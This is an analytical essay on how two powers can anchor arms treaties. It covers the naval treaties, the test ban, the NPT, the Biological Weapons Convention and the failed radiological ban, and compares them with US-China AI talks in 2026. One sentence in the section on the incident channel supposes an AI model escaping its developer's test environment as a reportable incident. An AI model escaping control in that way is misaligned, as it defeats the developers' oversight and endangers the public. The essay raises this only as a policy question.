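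The Depression, Manchuria and the fear of assassination explain the timing of the revolt much better than the insults of 1919 and 1924 do. Army officers contributed indirectly by seizing Manchuria and helping to intimidate civilian politicians, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, generals as well as diplomats warned the admirals against provoking an arms race. Resentment over status gave the admirals an argument that the public could follow more easily than calculations about cruisers.

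### What better terms might have achieved

A larger battleship allowance would have pleased French deputies without changing what France built. A promise of help against Germany might have persuaded France to accept limits on its cruisers and submarines, so the lack of that promise did more damage than the battleship ratio. Italy's complaint was against France, and Britain and America could not have satisfied both France and Italy.

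A 70 per cent ratio for Japan in 1922 would have met its navy's official requirement and deprived Katō Kanji of his best military argument. But he would still have claimed equality as a right, and the Depression and the seizure of Manchuria would probably still have followed. The higher ratio would also have made the treaty less acceptable in Washington and London. Japan's grievance was so dangerous because the officers who felt it most strongly gained control of a navy the other two powers could not ignore. French nationalists were just as bitter in 1922, but the government they helped into office ratified the treaty.

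## Why other states signed or refused treaties drafted by the United States and the Soviet Union

Britain and the United States could not keep their limits on fleet size after Japan left. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate some refusals in the 1960s, because no third country's nuclear arsenal came close to theirs. They drafted several arms treaties together, sometimes with Britain, and asked all other states to sign. Most governments signed, a few refused for decades, and one joint draft never became a treaty.

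### How two states can start and why others follow

A state that gives up weapons makes its rivals safer whether or not they give up theirs, so each would like the others to go first. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that cooperation can begin even if some states stay out, as long as the group is large enough for each member to gain more from the others' restraint than it loses by its own. The political scientist Duncan Snidal applied this idea to relations between states in response to "hegemonic stability theory", which since the early 1970s had explained open trade by the presence of a single dominant power, as Gowa (2011) recounts in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. Snidal replied that a few large states could together fill that role.

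Suppose each of two superpowers loses 3 units of benefit by limiting its own arsenal and gains 5 when the other limits its arsenal. If both do so, each gains 2 overall, even if no other state joins. If a small state's restraint is worth only 0.1 to a superpower, a superpower would need more than thirty small partners to gain anything without its rival. The two superpowers therefore have good reason to agree with each other first.

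A small state that already benefits from the superpowers' restraint has no obvious reason to sign. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) offers an explanation of why such states join. States can join an agreement voluntarily even though it leaves them worse off than they were before it existed, because the states that benefit would go ahead without them and being left out would be worse still. Gruber calls this ability to proceed without the others "go-it-alone power". His later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009), adds that the founders of Europe's monetary system were able to eliminate the previous status quo as an option.

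For example, a state might value the situation before the treaty at 10, joining at 6 and staying out once the treaty exists at 3. It signs because 6 is more than 3, even though it ends up worse off than before the treaty. If staying out is worth 7, it refuses unless the founders offer concessions worth more than 1.

| Case | Old situation | Signing | Staying out | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
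| Pressure works | 10 | 6 | 3 | Signs, and is 4 worse off than before |
| Pressure is too weak | 10 | 6 | 7 | Refuses |
| Founders add a concession worth 1.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7 | Signs, and is 2.5 worse off than before |
| The treaty suits the state | 10 | 12 | 9 | Signs, and is 2 better off than before |

The value a state placed on the old situation does not affect whether it signs, because it can no longer choose that situation. That value may matter later, if its government feels cheated and looks for a way to leave the treaty.

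Gruber built his theory on trade and money, and it fits arms control less well. A country outside a trade bloc loses sales to the members, but a country outside an arms treaty may benefit, since its rivals have promised to go without weapons and it has not. Two superpowers that want a wide treaty therefore have to make signing more attractive or penalise refusal in some other way, perhaps by withholding aid, reactor fuel or military protection. Outsiders can also band together against the founders. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join when joining goes against balance-of-power logic, but disputes his explanation of why such balancing has declined.

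### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty comes close to Schelling's case. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out most of the world's tests, so each gained from the other's restraint, and together they would reduce radioactive fallout even if nobody else signed. About a hundred other governments signed within months, nearly all of them with no plans to carry out the tests it banned.

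France and China, which both planned to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960 and still wanted a hydrogen bomb, and China was about a year from its first test. The ban would have stopped newer nuclear powers from getting the kind of results that the United States and the Soviet Union already had from years of atmospheric tests. President Charles de Gaulle said that the treaty would change little while the two superpowers kept their arsenals, and that France would go on arming itself. John F. Kennedy offered help that might have made French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle turned it down. Beijing called the treaty a fraud that protected a nuclear monopoly, and instead proposed a world conference on destroying all nuclear weapons.

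France and China had reason to be suspicious of the test ban. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, one of the main purposes of the test-ban talks was to inhibit the spread of nuclear weapons. Both countries had far more to gain by staying out than by signing, and neither superpower could impose a penalty large enough to change that. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The superpowers kept to the ban anyway, since both were so far ahead that French and Chinese tests did not threaten them.

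The treaty also gave its drafters legal privileges that Britain and America had not had under the naval treaty of 1922. It could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it, and any of the three could veto an amendment.

### The identical drafts of August 1967

The superpowers could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons by themselves. They could promise never to give another country a bomb, but that would not prevent India or Sweden from building one. The superpowers needed other countries' signatures, which gave those countries something to bargain with.

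Before they could agree on a non-proliferation treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had to settle a dispute over West Germany. The United States was planning a multilateral nuclear force, in which NATO allies would share control of nuclear weapons, and Moscow saw this as a way of giving the West Germans a bomb. For years, Washington cared more about the force than about a treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret history, records that the United States voted against an Irish resolution on non-proliferation in 1960. In April 1964, President Lyndon Johnson told officials to keep working towards the force.

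By August 1965 the plan was fading, and serious talks became possible. They took place in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which consisted of five NATO states, five states from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned states. France left its seat empty. The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairmen, and in the autumn of 1966 they began to negotiate in private. By the end of the year they had tentatively agreed on the central rules, under which nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons and other states would not acquire them.

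The United States then spent months answering its allies' questions about what the rules allowed. It told them they could still take part in NATO nuclear planning and host American weapons under American control. It passed these answers to the Soviet Union, which did not challenge them. Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) argues that the two governments worded the first two articles precisely to make them compatible with NATO's arrangements. The Soviet Union had thus accepted a concession to America's allies before the non-aligned states saw a text.

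On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts. Documents collected in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that they had left the article on inspections blank because they could not agree on it, and that they mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. That autumn, a dozen governments sent amendments or comments, including Japan and Switzerland, which had no seat on the committee.

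| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Treaty of 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Blank | International inspection of non-nuclear states, which could negotiate terms singly or as a group | West European states in Euratom |
| Disarmament | General words in the preamble | Article VI, a pledge to negotiate in good faith | Mexico and other non-aligned states |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop and use it | The same right, with a firmer promise of access to technology | Mexico and other non-nuclear states |
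| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, followed by a vote on extension | Italy and West Germany |

Inspections divided the superpowers as well as their allies. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect every non-nuclear member. The countries of Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, already inspected one another and wanted to keep their own system. To Soviet officials, this looked like NATO members inspecting themselves. In November 1967 the Americans proposed that states could deal with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". The Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov said top officials in Moscow regarded the American position as an ultimatum. He also warned that the non-nuclear countries were uniting against both superpowers, which left the two a month or two to agree. The Soviet Union gave way in January 1968.

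Many non-nuclear states also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, because the nuclear powers would be exempt. In December 1967 the United States offered to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors, except those with direct national security significance. Britain promised to do the same, but neither offer limited the two countries' weapons.

Mexico won the most concessions for the non-aligned states. It had been leading negotiations for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America, which gave it some authority on the subject. In September 1967 it proposed an article obliging the nuclear powers to act on disarmament. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018) traces Article VI to non-nuclear states' fear that the treaty would make their second-class status permanent. French politicians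 had made the same complaint about naval ratios in 1922.

### Cheap concessions and expensive ones

The superpowers gave up little in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament, but accepted no deadline, numerical targets or penalty for failure. The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted by the National Security Archive, finds it "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously". Yet non-nuclear governments have cited the article at every review of the treaty, and Duarte (2018), in *Unmet Promise*, lists the failure to honour it among their main grievances.

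The United States and the Soviet Union refused the demands that would have required more of them. Duarte reports that non-aligned delegations wanted a clear ban on placing nuclear weapons in other countries and limits on the nuclear powers' own arsenals, but the treaty included neither. Romania asked the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none, but the drafters could not agree on this. Vorontsov objected to an American version because it could have protected West Germany, a non-nuclear state with American nuclear weapons on its territory. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead sponsored a Security Council resolution, outside the treaty, that offered help to a member threatened with nuclear attack. Each of the three could veto any action by the Council, so they could later block the help they had offered.

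The limit on duration was a more valuable concession. Italy had suggested 15 years, and according to an American briefing paper held by the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept less than 20 to 25. The treaty's founders would therefore need the other members to agree to an extension in 1995. By then, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the European allies had dropped their opposition to a permanent treaty, and only the Non-Aligned Movement still opposed it. In May 1995 more than 170 countries extended the treaty indefinitely and without conditions, and the non-nuclear states thereby gave up the leverage that Italy and West Germany had won for them.

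The co-chairmen also used their control of the committee. Not all the members agreed to the co-chairmen's joint draft of 11 March 1968. According to Duarte, the co-chairmen then sent it to the UN General Assembly on their own authority, with the unsuccessful amendments in an addendum. American officials planned to isolate countries close to building a bomb, such as India, from the much larger number with no prospect of doing so. They also tried to avoid further changes but had to accept some of Mexico's. On 12 June the Assembly commended the seventh version of the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The three sponsors and 59 other states signed on 1 July.

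### West Germany, India and the other "problem countries"

The next part of the American agency's history (U.S. Department of State, 2018) lists nine "problem countries" as of early 1968: Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Six had signed by the time the treaty took effect in March 1970. Brazil joined in the 1990s, but India and Israel have never joined.

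West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but it did not want the Non-Proliferation Treaty to weaken NATO's plans to defend it. Its officials also asked whether a future European federation could inherit British and French weapons, and the United States said it could. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger wanted a shorter, more flexible treaty, while his finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, opposed it altogether. But Kiesinger told his defence advisers that Bonn should act as a good ally and not stand in the way. West Germany relied on American troops and nuclear weapons, so refusing to sign could have done it serious harm. Willy Brandt's government signed in 1969.

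Before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany secured protection for NATO's nuclear arrangements, the Euratom formula, a limited duration and the prospect of review conferences every five years. President Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty. According to Popp, in *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2017), the historian Andreas Lutsch argues that Bonn never intended to acquire its own bomb and was seeking a stronger position within NATO. If so, West Germany gave up much less by signing than Moscow supposed.

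In late 1967 Canada's envoy warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that his parliament would probably review aid and nuclear cooperation if India did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She replied that with China behind her and Pakistan nearby, she had to keep open the option of building a bomb. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Losing Canadian aid would have hurt India, but being defenceless against China would have been worse, so India refused to sign.

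Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's atomic energy commission and opposed a nuclear explosives programme, told the Americans he might change his mind about the treaty in return for a freeze on the superpowers' forces, stronger guarantees against nuclear attack, and the same rules on peaceful nuclear explosions for every country. In the worked example, a concession worth more than 1 was enough. India wanted much more, and the superpowers were not willing to grant it. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

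One refusal could also lead to others. Japanese diplomats told the American ambassador in Pakistan that the Pakistani government would not sign unless India did, and American officials expected Argentina and Chile to follow Brazil. A treaty that bound Pakistan but not India would have made Pakistan less safe. A rival's signature can likewise encourage a state to sign, because it makes signing less risky.

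Of the six states that signed by March 1970, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia were American allies, and Romania was a Soviet one. India and Israel, which did not sign, had no formal guarantee from either superpower. This suggests that superpower protection, and the risk of losing it, strongly influenced states' decisions. However, Yugoslavia signed without an alliance, and Brazil refused despite belonging to an American-led defence pact. American protection was worth less to Brazil because it faced no nuclear-armed neighbour, and it wanted the right to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering.

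Even American allies delayed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in order to bargain. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing what would happen in his region, and American officials found that his atomic energy staff wanted to be able to make a bomb at very short notice. Australia ratified only in 1973, after a Labor government took office. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

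### Why the treaty worked without France and China

France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Both had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, so the treaty would have allowed them to keep their arsenals. Refusing to join did not subject them to inspections or require them to give up any weapons, and it let them avoid endorsing an order that the United States and the Soviet Union had designed.

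France criticised the Non-Proliferation Treaty but also helped it. De Gaulle regarded the Geneva committee as a propaganda exercise and wanted direct talks among the five nuclear powers. His defence minister said that the treaty would tie non-nuclear states more closely to the superpowers. But France told the General Assembly that it would behave exactly as the treaty's members did, and Vorontsov said that French officials had promised to work behind the scenes for a West German signature. The treaty suited France because it left France as the only nuclear power on the western European mainland.

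China took no part in the negotiations. It had no seat in the United Nations until 1971, and nobody invited it to join the Geneva committee. In 1966 the United States asked it to help explore a world disarmament conference, but Beijing refused, linking its refusal to the Vietnam War. By then the superpowers had decided to proceed without China. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had said in September 1963 that an agreement would be worthwhile without either France or China. American officials reasoned in 1964 that insisting on a Chinese signature would make any treaty impossible.

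The United States and the Soviet Union could accept a Non-Proliferation Treaty without France and China because they mainly wanted to stop new countries from acquiring the bomb. China's absence still weakened the treaty indirectly, since its arsenal was India's main reason for refusing to sign.

### Collusion or compromise

Scholars have long described the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb for technology and promises of disarmament, or as a cartel that protected the countries already armed. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines these views in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states would rather have few nuclear powers in the world and will stay unarmed if others do. A few want the bomb anyway, and if they get it, some of their neighbours will want it too. The superpowers have to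 coerce the few states that want the bomb anyway, which they can manage only because there are not many of them.

The model also explains why the United States and the Soviet Union needed each other. A superpower that punishes its own ally for seeking a bomb strains the alliance, and its rival could take advantage. When the two enforce the treaty together, both bear that strain and neither exploits the other's. Coe and Vaynman find support for the model in the NPT negotiations and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

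They believe the two powers began to collude because France and China had become difficult allies once they had bombs. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), disagrees. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about Germany, and that the United States changed course because sharing nuclear weapons with allies became much more dangerous once Soviet missiles made American cities vulnerable. Nuti has a good case on the Soviet side, since Moscow was attacking NATO's nuclear plans before China had a bomb. However, his objection is to the explanation of why the two powers colluded, and it leaves the evidence that they did largely intact.

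Roland Popp describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as beginning in superpower collusion and ending in a global compromise. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the basic provisions in late 1966, then worked together to finish the text and steer it through international institutions. Other chapters in the same volume show how smaller states affected the negotiations. Mexico used its regional role to influence the text. Romania kept the Warsaw Pact from reaching a common position for a long time, but this also gave Moscow an excuse not to consult its allies seriously. In the end, Romania had to accept a finished draft. Hunt, in *The Birth of an International Community*, likewise credits both superpower collaboration and Latin American leadership.

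Both accounts fit because they describe different articles of the NPT. The superpowers settled the ban on transferring and acquiring weapons largely between themselves, though the Americans consulted their allies, and other delegations changed it little afterwards. Other states had much more influence over inspections, peaceful uses of nuclear energy, disarmament and the treaty's duration. No third country had a part in first settling the NPT's main terms comparable to Japan's part in the Washington naval treaty in 1921, so in that respect the NPT looks more like an agreement with a two-power core.

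The NPT gives less support to Gruber's claim that members may be worse off than before. American officials noted that the overwhelming majority of states had no prospect of developing nuclear weapons and would gain security from the treaty. These states are in the last row of the worked example, where signing is worth 12. Gruber's theory applies to perhaps a handful of governments that could have built a bomb and signed under pressure. Italy, which was unhappy about second-class status, may have been one. Even these governments were partly defending an option they might never have used.

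Two superpowers may not enforce a treaty better than one. *Durable institution under fire* suggests that the NPT's success may be a product of Cold War bipolarity, when the two leaders cooperated to promote it. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness* (2024), argue that bipolarity gave hold-outs opportunities to evade superpower pressure, and that American non-proliferation policy grew stronger after the Soviet collapse. France, China, Argentina, Brazil and Chile all joined the treaty in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had broken up. American power was not the only reason, since Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and ended their nuclear rivalry.

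### The matching drafts on biological weapons

By 1971 the superpowers were used to drafting treaties together. The talks on biological weapons had begun when Britain proposed dealing with these weapons before chemical ones, which armies found more useful and would be slower to give up. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty on both until March 1971. On 5 August the United States submitted a draft, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted another. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, the two drafts differed only in their titles.

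The Geneva committee finished the Biological Weapons Convention on 28 September, less than eight weeks later. The NPT had taken nearly ten months to get from identical drafts to a vote in the General Assembly. In December the Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to none.

Equal treatment helps explain the speed. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy the same weapons they asked everyone else to renounce, so other states could not complain of a two-tier system. President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969. The convention also had no inspections, which avoided a repeat of the Euratom dispute. States that wanted a chemical weapons ban got only a promise to continue negotiating one.

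The convention was easier to sign because it had three depositaries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, each of which could accept signatures. A legal history by the United Nations explains that this helped with governments that were not UN members or that some states did not recognise. East Germany, for example, could sign in Moscow without asking Washington to recognise it.

France and China also stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention until 1984. France objected to its lack of verification, which was a serious flaw. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's two main drafters, was its worst violator and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Many other states were willing to join partly because cheating was so hard to detect.

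### The radiological draft that failed

In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The negotiating body in Geneva, by then called the Committee on Disarmament, set up a working group on the proposal the next year. Discussion continued through the 1980s, but the committee never adopted a treaty.

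No country was known to have radiological weapons, so a ban would have made few states safer. Several non-aligned delegations thought it a distraction from nuclear disarmament. Some also disliked a definition that left out nuclear explosives, because it might seem to accept nuclear weapons as legitimate. Sweden argued that an attack on a nuclear power station was a more realistic way to spread radiation over a large area, and wanted the treaty to forbid such attacks. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made this concern more pressing. A ban on such attacks would have restricted what the superpowers could bomb in a war, and they resisted combining the two subjects.

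The superpowers had also lost control of procedure. In 1968 the American and Soviet co-chairmen had forwarded a text without everyone's agreement. After a special session of the General Assembly in 1978, the two countries no longer chaired the committee permanently, and members took turns in the chair. The committee's forty members worked by consensus, so in 1979 a single government could block a text.

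The consensus rule only partly explains the failure. In 1996 India blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests in the same forum, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Supporters of the radiological treaty could have tried something similar, but they had little reason to, because the treaty would have changed little and relations between the superpowers had worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

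### What turned a joint draft into a wide treaty

Once the superpowers agreed on a text, they could put it before other governments. The text became a widely accepted treaty when most of those governments already preferred the new rule to having no rule, as they did in 1963, 1968 and 1971. The draft treaty on radiological weapons offered them almost nothing, and the superpowers had no reason to use money or goodwill to persuade them.

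Pressure mattered for the minority of states that stood to lose something by signing. It worked on those that depended on a superpower, such as West Germany, which could not easily risk its American protection, but not on India, which could manage without Canadian aid. The superpowers also needed to offer concessions that mattered more to other states than to themselves. They could offer Mexico a disarmament pledge and the Germans a time limit and a role for Euratom, but they would not offer India a freeze on their own arsenals or Sweden a ban on bombing reactors.

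The United States and the Soviet Union's control of the Geneva committee helped them limit amendments and move a text forward despite objections. It could not make other states sign, and India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The two powers lost that control in 1978, just before their draft treaty on radiological weapons failed. That draft was also the weakest of the four, so the case cannot show how much procedure mattered.

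The superpowers could also do without the states that refused to sign. France and China stayed outside all three successful treaties for years, and neither superpower left as a result. The French and Chinese arsenals were comparatively small, and France largely kept to the NPT's rules anyway. Japan's navy in 1936, by contrast, was too large for Britain and the United States to ignore.

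## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and how the pair compares with Britain and America

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. An American minister said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The governments had published no joint text on these points, none of which limits what either country may build. Britain and the United States had gone further by 15 November 1921, when Balfour accepted in principle a plan that named the ships each navy would scrap.

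### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Each government issued its own account. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies.

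The two delegations were also badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces the mismatch to different aims. Beijing mainly wanted the talks to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, and Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

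On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025.

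### The summits of May and September 2026

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start new government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters that the first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, but was unlikely to solve any major problem.

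The first meeting was held in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's trade negotiations, led the Chinese side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

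Putting the trade negotiators in charge fixed the mismatch at Geneva, since Bessent and He do similar jobs. It also tied the AI talks to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. But the connection might also help, because negotiators who handle tariffs as well as AI have more to exchange than AI specialists would. In 1921 Katō accepted a lower naval ratio because he could get something else in return.

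Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together, and they are nearly the same. In the American version, from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese version, from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed on an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

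The White House added that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, but the Chinese list does not use it. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Officials can hold talks under two names, but a treaty would have to define the technology it covered.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

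Some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union defined theirs more exactly. Their memorandum of June 1963 routed the telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. In 1971 they added a list of events that each had to report, including any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Negotiators on AI would have to decide, for example, whether each country must report a model that escapes from its developer's test environment, or only a cyberattack that has already crossed a border.

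The two countries' armed forces also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

### Ten days in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private body in New York, that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*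 that he said the countries were still establishing the dialogue.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less hopeful the same day. He told reporters that there had been conversations at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy under licence.

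The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

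Trump also spoke against common rules for AI that day. He told foreign leaders that its "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His position is compatible with a channel for reporting incidents and a promise about one's own armed forces, because neither regulates companies, but not with a limit on training or releasing models.

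There is no public sign that the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. EconoTimes described it on 17 November as still to come, and neither government is known to have reported it since. The US government may count as the exchange the conversation in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has announced a document on AI for the meeting, though Rubio expected the subject to come up. The tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce have also been left to that meeting. Citing unnamed sources, Patrick (2026) reported in July in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the American hosts had pared back the group's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

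### What the presidents agreed about military decisions

The claim of a military agreement comes from Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement in two ways that are not equivalent.

| Statement | Decisions it covers | Role for humans | Who reported it |
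|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The use of nuclear weapons | Control | Both governments |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | None in particular; AI in general | Control | China |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, broad version | Any military decision that AI makes | Involvement | United States |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, narrow version | The launch of a major military operation | Involvement | United States |

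Suppose a commander approves an operation and drones then choose their own targets. This satisfies the narrow version, because a human launched the operation, but breaks the broad version, because each choice of target is a military decision. "Major" also needs a definition, and "involved" could mean anything from approving every shot to watching a screen.

China's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one, but it concerns what the countries should do and does not refer to armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms it, the evidence supports an oral understanding of uncertain scope. The Lima statement is narrower but better documented, because both governments published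 it.

### How much of frontier AI the two control

The strongest public models in late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, but these are some months behind the strongest American models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* also showed the two countries ahead, with 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the two countries' share of the most capable models was probably even higher.

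The two countries also dominate AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 large clusters of AI chips. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset, and China had 15 per cent.

Britain and the United States held a smaller share of naval power. The 1922 ceilings gave them 61 per cent of the five navies' capital-ship tonnage, or 80 per cent with Japan included. Japan was strong enough to undermine any agreement between the other two. No third country has a comparable position in AI computing today, which is the best reason to think that two powers could form the core of an agreement by themselves.

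The United States and China, however, are much less equal in computing power than Britain and America were in naval strength when they accepted parity. Hughes's measure of existing strength, applied to the clusters in this data, would give China one-fifth of the American allowance. Japan's navy strongly opposed three-fifths. China would do far better if negotiators compared the quality of models, because its models are only months behind. As in 1921, the choice of measure would determine much of the result before anyone discussed a ratio.

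These figures stop in early 2025 and, by the researchers' estimate, cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Chinese owners also have good reason to hide what they have. Clusters are counted by location, so one in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents all of it. The American rule of 16 November is aimed at this kind of renting.

A lead in computing power does not fully protect a lead in models, because developers can copy some of what a stronger model does. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model very many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires access to the stronger model but far less computing power than its developer used. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*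 (2026).

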